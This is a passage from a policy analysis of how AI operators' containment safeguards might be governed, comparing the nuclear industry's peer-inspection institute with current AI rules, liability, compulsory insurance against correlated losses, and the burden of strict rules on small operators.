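### How much credit the institute deserves

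In the early 1980s, a typical nuclear plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2007, most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year and the median output was above 91%, according to INPO. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

An independent analysis of unplanned outages also found a large improvement. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and measured each plant's risk of an unplanned outage while it was running. Most of these outages begin with an emergency shutdown, which puts heavy stress on equipment. The average risk fell by about half between the late 1970s and the late 1980s. The fall was statistically significant at 27 plants, and no plant had a significant rise.

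The worst plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. Improving the worst plants helps an uneven fleet most. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, since plants with unusually bad records tend to do better later. But chance would also have made many of the best plants look worse, and the estimated risk fell at all but three of the 47 plants. The riskiest plant still had more than eight times the outage risk of the safest. Reactors run by the same company at the same site usually performed alike, which suggests that management mattered, although most of these pairs also shared a design.

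It is much harder to say what INPO contributed, because after the accident the NRC also inspected plants more often, required better training and kept some plants closed for years. David and colleagues argue that ordinary experience is unlikely to explain the results, since improvement usually slows as plants age but here it accelerated after 1985, though their data cannot separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

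Some of the later improvement may have come from deregulation instead. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after utilities sold reactors to independent companies and price regulation ended. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected several problems in this line of research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when the data for 2008 and 2009 were excluded.

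Fewer outages also do not guarantee safety. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants before the accident, although it had the same valve flaw as the reactor that melted. In 2002, after two decades of peer inspections, INPO had to warn its members about serious damage to a reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A poor safety culture had contributed to the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it.

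### What AI operators lack

| Condition | US nuclear power | AI operators |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | 26 companies in 2010 | Thousands, with new ones all the time |
| Location | 66 fixed sites | Often unknown, especially for self-hosted models |
| Insurer | One mutual company | Many, and some operators have no cover |
| Permission to operate | A licence that the NRC can suspend | An account with a supplier, or nothing for open weights |
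| Shared consequences | One accident can threaten the whole industry | One failure may cost other operators nothing |

Peer inspections as intensive as the nuclear industry's would also need far more staff than INPO's total of about 400. Visiting 5,000 operators every two years, with 20 inspectors spending two weeks at each, would take about 2,000 full-time inspectors, not counting time for preparation or report writing.

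The oil-spill commission had similar doubts about copying the institute. Oil companies are more varied than nuclear utilities, work in changing locations and worry that inspectors will reveal their technology to competitors. The commission still recommended an industry institute, but only as a supplement to government regulation.

AI suppliers and the large cloud companies meet more of these conditions than operators do. They are few and easy to find, and a disaster involving one company's model could lead to restrictions on all of them. They could set up their own institute and require customers with powerful agents to meet its standards, much as an airline association could forbid its members to accept bags from airlines that don't screen them. A customer that didn't meet them would lose access to every member's models, but could still download an open-weight one.

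### Which duties fall on operators

Existing AI rules apply mainly to suppliers.

| Rule | Duties on suppliers | Duties on operators |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | Human oversight, monitoring, logs and incident reports, for high-risk uses only |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans for the most advanced models and report serious incidents | None |
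| White House accord | Voluntary commitments by six companies | None |
| Paris Call | Voluntary commitments by the companies that signed | None for those that did not sign |

The EU's AI Act, which calls operators "deployers", classifies a use as high-risk mostly by its purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, so an agent with access to a company's code and payments may fall outside the category. The minimum period for keeping logs is six months, too short to have preserved the logs of a January failure until August. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

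Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, put duties on companies that use AI, but it targeted discrimination in decisions about people. Older cybersecurity laws are more relevant to containment failures. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy and health to manage security risks and report significant incidents, but it exempts most small firms.

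SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary, with federal legislation possible later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards a month later. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

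The accord could still improve containment inside the six companies, where some of the known failures occurred. But voluntary self-policing has a poor record when no regulator backs it. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

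The Paris Call of November 2026 has more signatories but is no stricter. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, a report by The Next Web, says six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

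A minimum standard for operators would fill the gap only if somebody enforced it. If inspectors visit each operator once every 20 years on average, the fine for lacking the $5,000 sandbox would have to be nearly $100,000 to make buying the sandbox cheaper. Suppliers could check far more often by requiring evidence of safeguards when a customer connects an agent to a hosted model. Touzet and colleagues point out that it is still unsettled who should carry out AI audits and how to share the results.

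Incident reports cost much less than inspections, but they cover only the failures that operators detect and admit. INPO's practice of sharing lessons without naming the plant is worth copying, because an operator that expects public blame has a reason not to report failures. A regulator would still need the operator's name in serious cases.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Courts can make operators pay for the harm they cause. In the unequal two-operator example, if B were liable for A's losses, the safeguard would be worth $300,000 to B instead of $200,000, so B would buy it. But proving who caused a loss can be difficult. Investigators took many months to trace the bag that held the Pan Am 103 bomb, and an AI operator may have kept no logs.

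Full compensation can also make the victim careless. If A must pay for all of B's losses, B has no financial reason to protect itself. Varian shows that strict liability (payment regardless of fault) therefore fails in a weakest-link system, where everyone has to take care. A negligence rule works better, because an operator pays only if it fell below the court's standard of care. A published minimum standard for containment could help courts set that standard.

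Neither rule has much effect on an operator that can't pay. If the small company with the $5,000 sandbox has assets of $500,000, it can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. Even with full liability, the sandbox would save it only $450 a year. If the company had to insure against the whole $20.2 million, an insurer would have to charge at least $20,200 a year without the sandbox but could charge $2,020 with it, so the company would save far more than the sandbox costs. This works only if the insurer can check that the sandbox is in use.

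### Why insurers fear thousands of losses at once

Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 operators for $1 million each, and each operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. The insurer expects five claims a year. If failures are independent, it will face more than 15 claims in only about one year in 14,000, so $15 million will nearly always cover a year's claims.

If half of the failures come instead from a flaw shared by every customer, the expected number of claims is still five a year. But once in 2,000 years on average, all 5,000 customers claim together and the insurer owes $5 billion, about a thousand years' worth of expected claims. A single large loss is easier to handle because the policy limit caps it and the insurer can pass part of it to others. NEIL (2025) aims to hold enough money for two losses at the policy limit, which is sensible for a few dozen separate nuclear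 sites but would be far too little for a flaw shared by thousands of AI operators.

Insurers have begun to limit their exposure. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from some policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an agent failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

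Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. Such policies could reward good containment if operators with better containment paid less for them. But the weakest operators are the least likely to buy them voluntarily, and without cover they have no insurer checking their safeguards. If governments made insurance compulsory, they might also have to pay for losses above some limit, because private insurers could refuse to cover a fleet-wide event.

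### Objections to strict rules

Rules with fixed costs weigh most heavily on small operators. A $40,000 audit takes 4% of annual revenue at a company with $1 million in revenue, but 0.004% at one with $1 billion. Many small operators use AI only for harmless tasks, so a rule that covered every deployment would mostly burden people who pose little risk. Limiting the rule to agents that can change outside systems, move money or run code without approval would avoid much of this cost.

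Strict rules can also concentrate power. If only large companies can afford to comply, small operators may have to buy ready-made agents from a few suppliers, whose flaws would affect more of the fleet. An association of large firms could use safety standards to shut out competitors. The oil-spill commission noted that executives would want protection against antitrust claims before joining a common safety body.

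Operators may also move beyond the reach of the rules. In the uneven fleet of 5,000, bringing the worst 50 operators up to the middle group's standard lowers fleet risk from 63% to 42%. If ten of the 50 instead switch to unfiltered open-weight models hosted abroad, and their yearly failure rate triples to 3 in 100, fleet risk falls only to 57%. The exposed Ollama servers were spread over 130 countries, so no single government could have regulated them all.

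Weak operators that are excluded may move elsewhere. This makes exclusion less attractive than it looks in the two-operator example, where B disappears from A's network. A free, well-designed sandbox gives weak operators a reason to stay within the rules. Cash payments are riskier because some operators might let their safeguards lapse to qualify.
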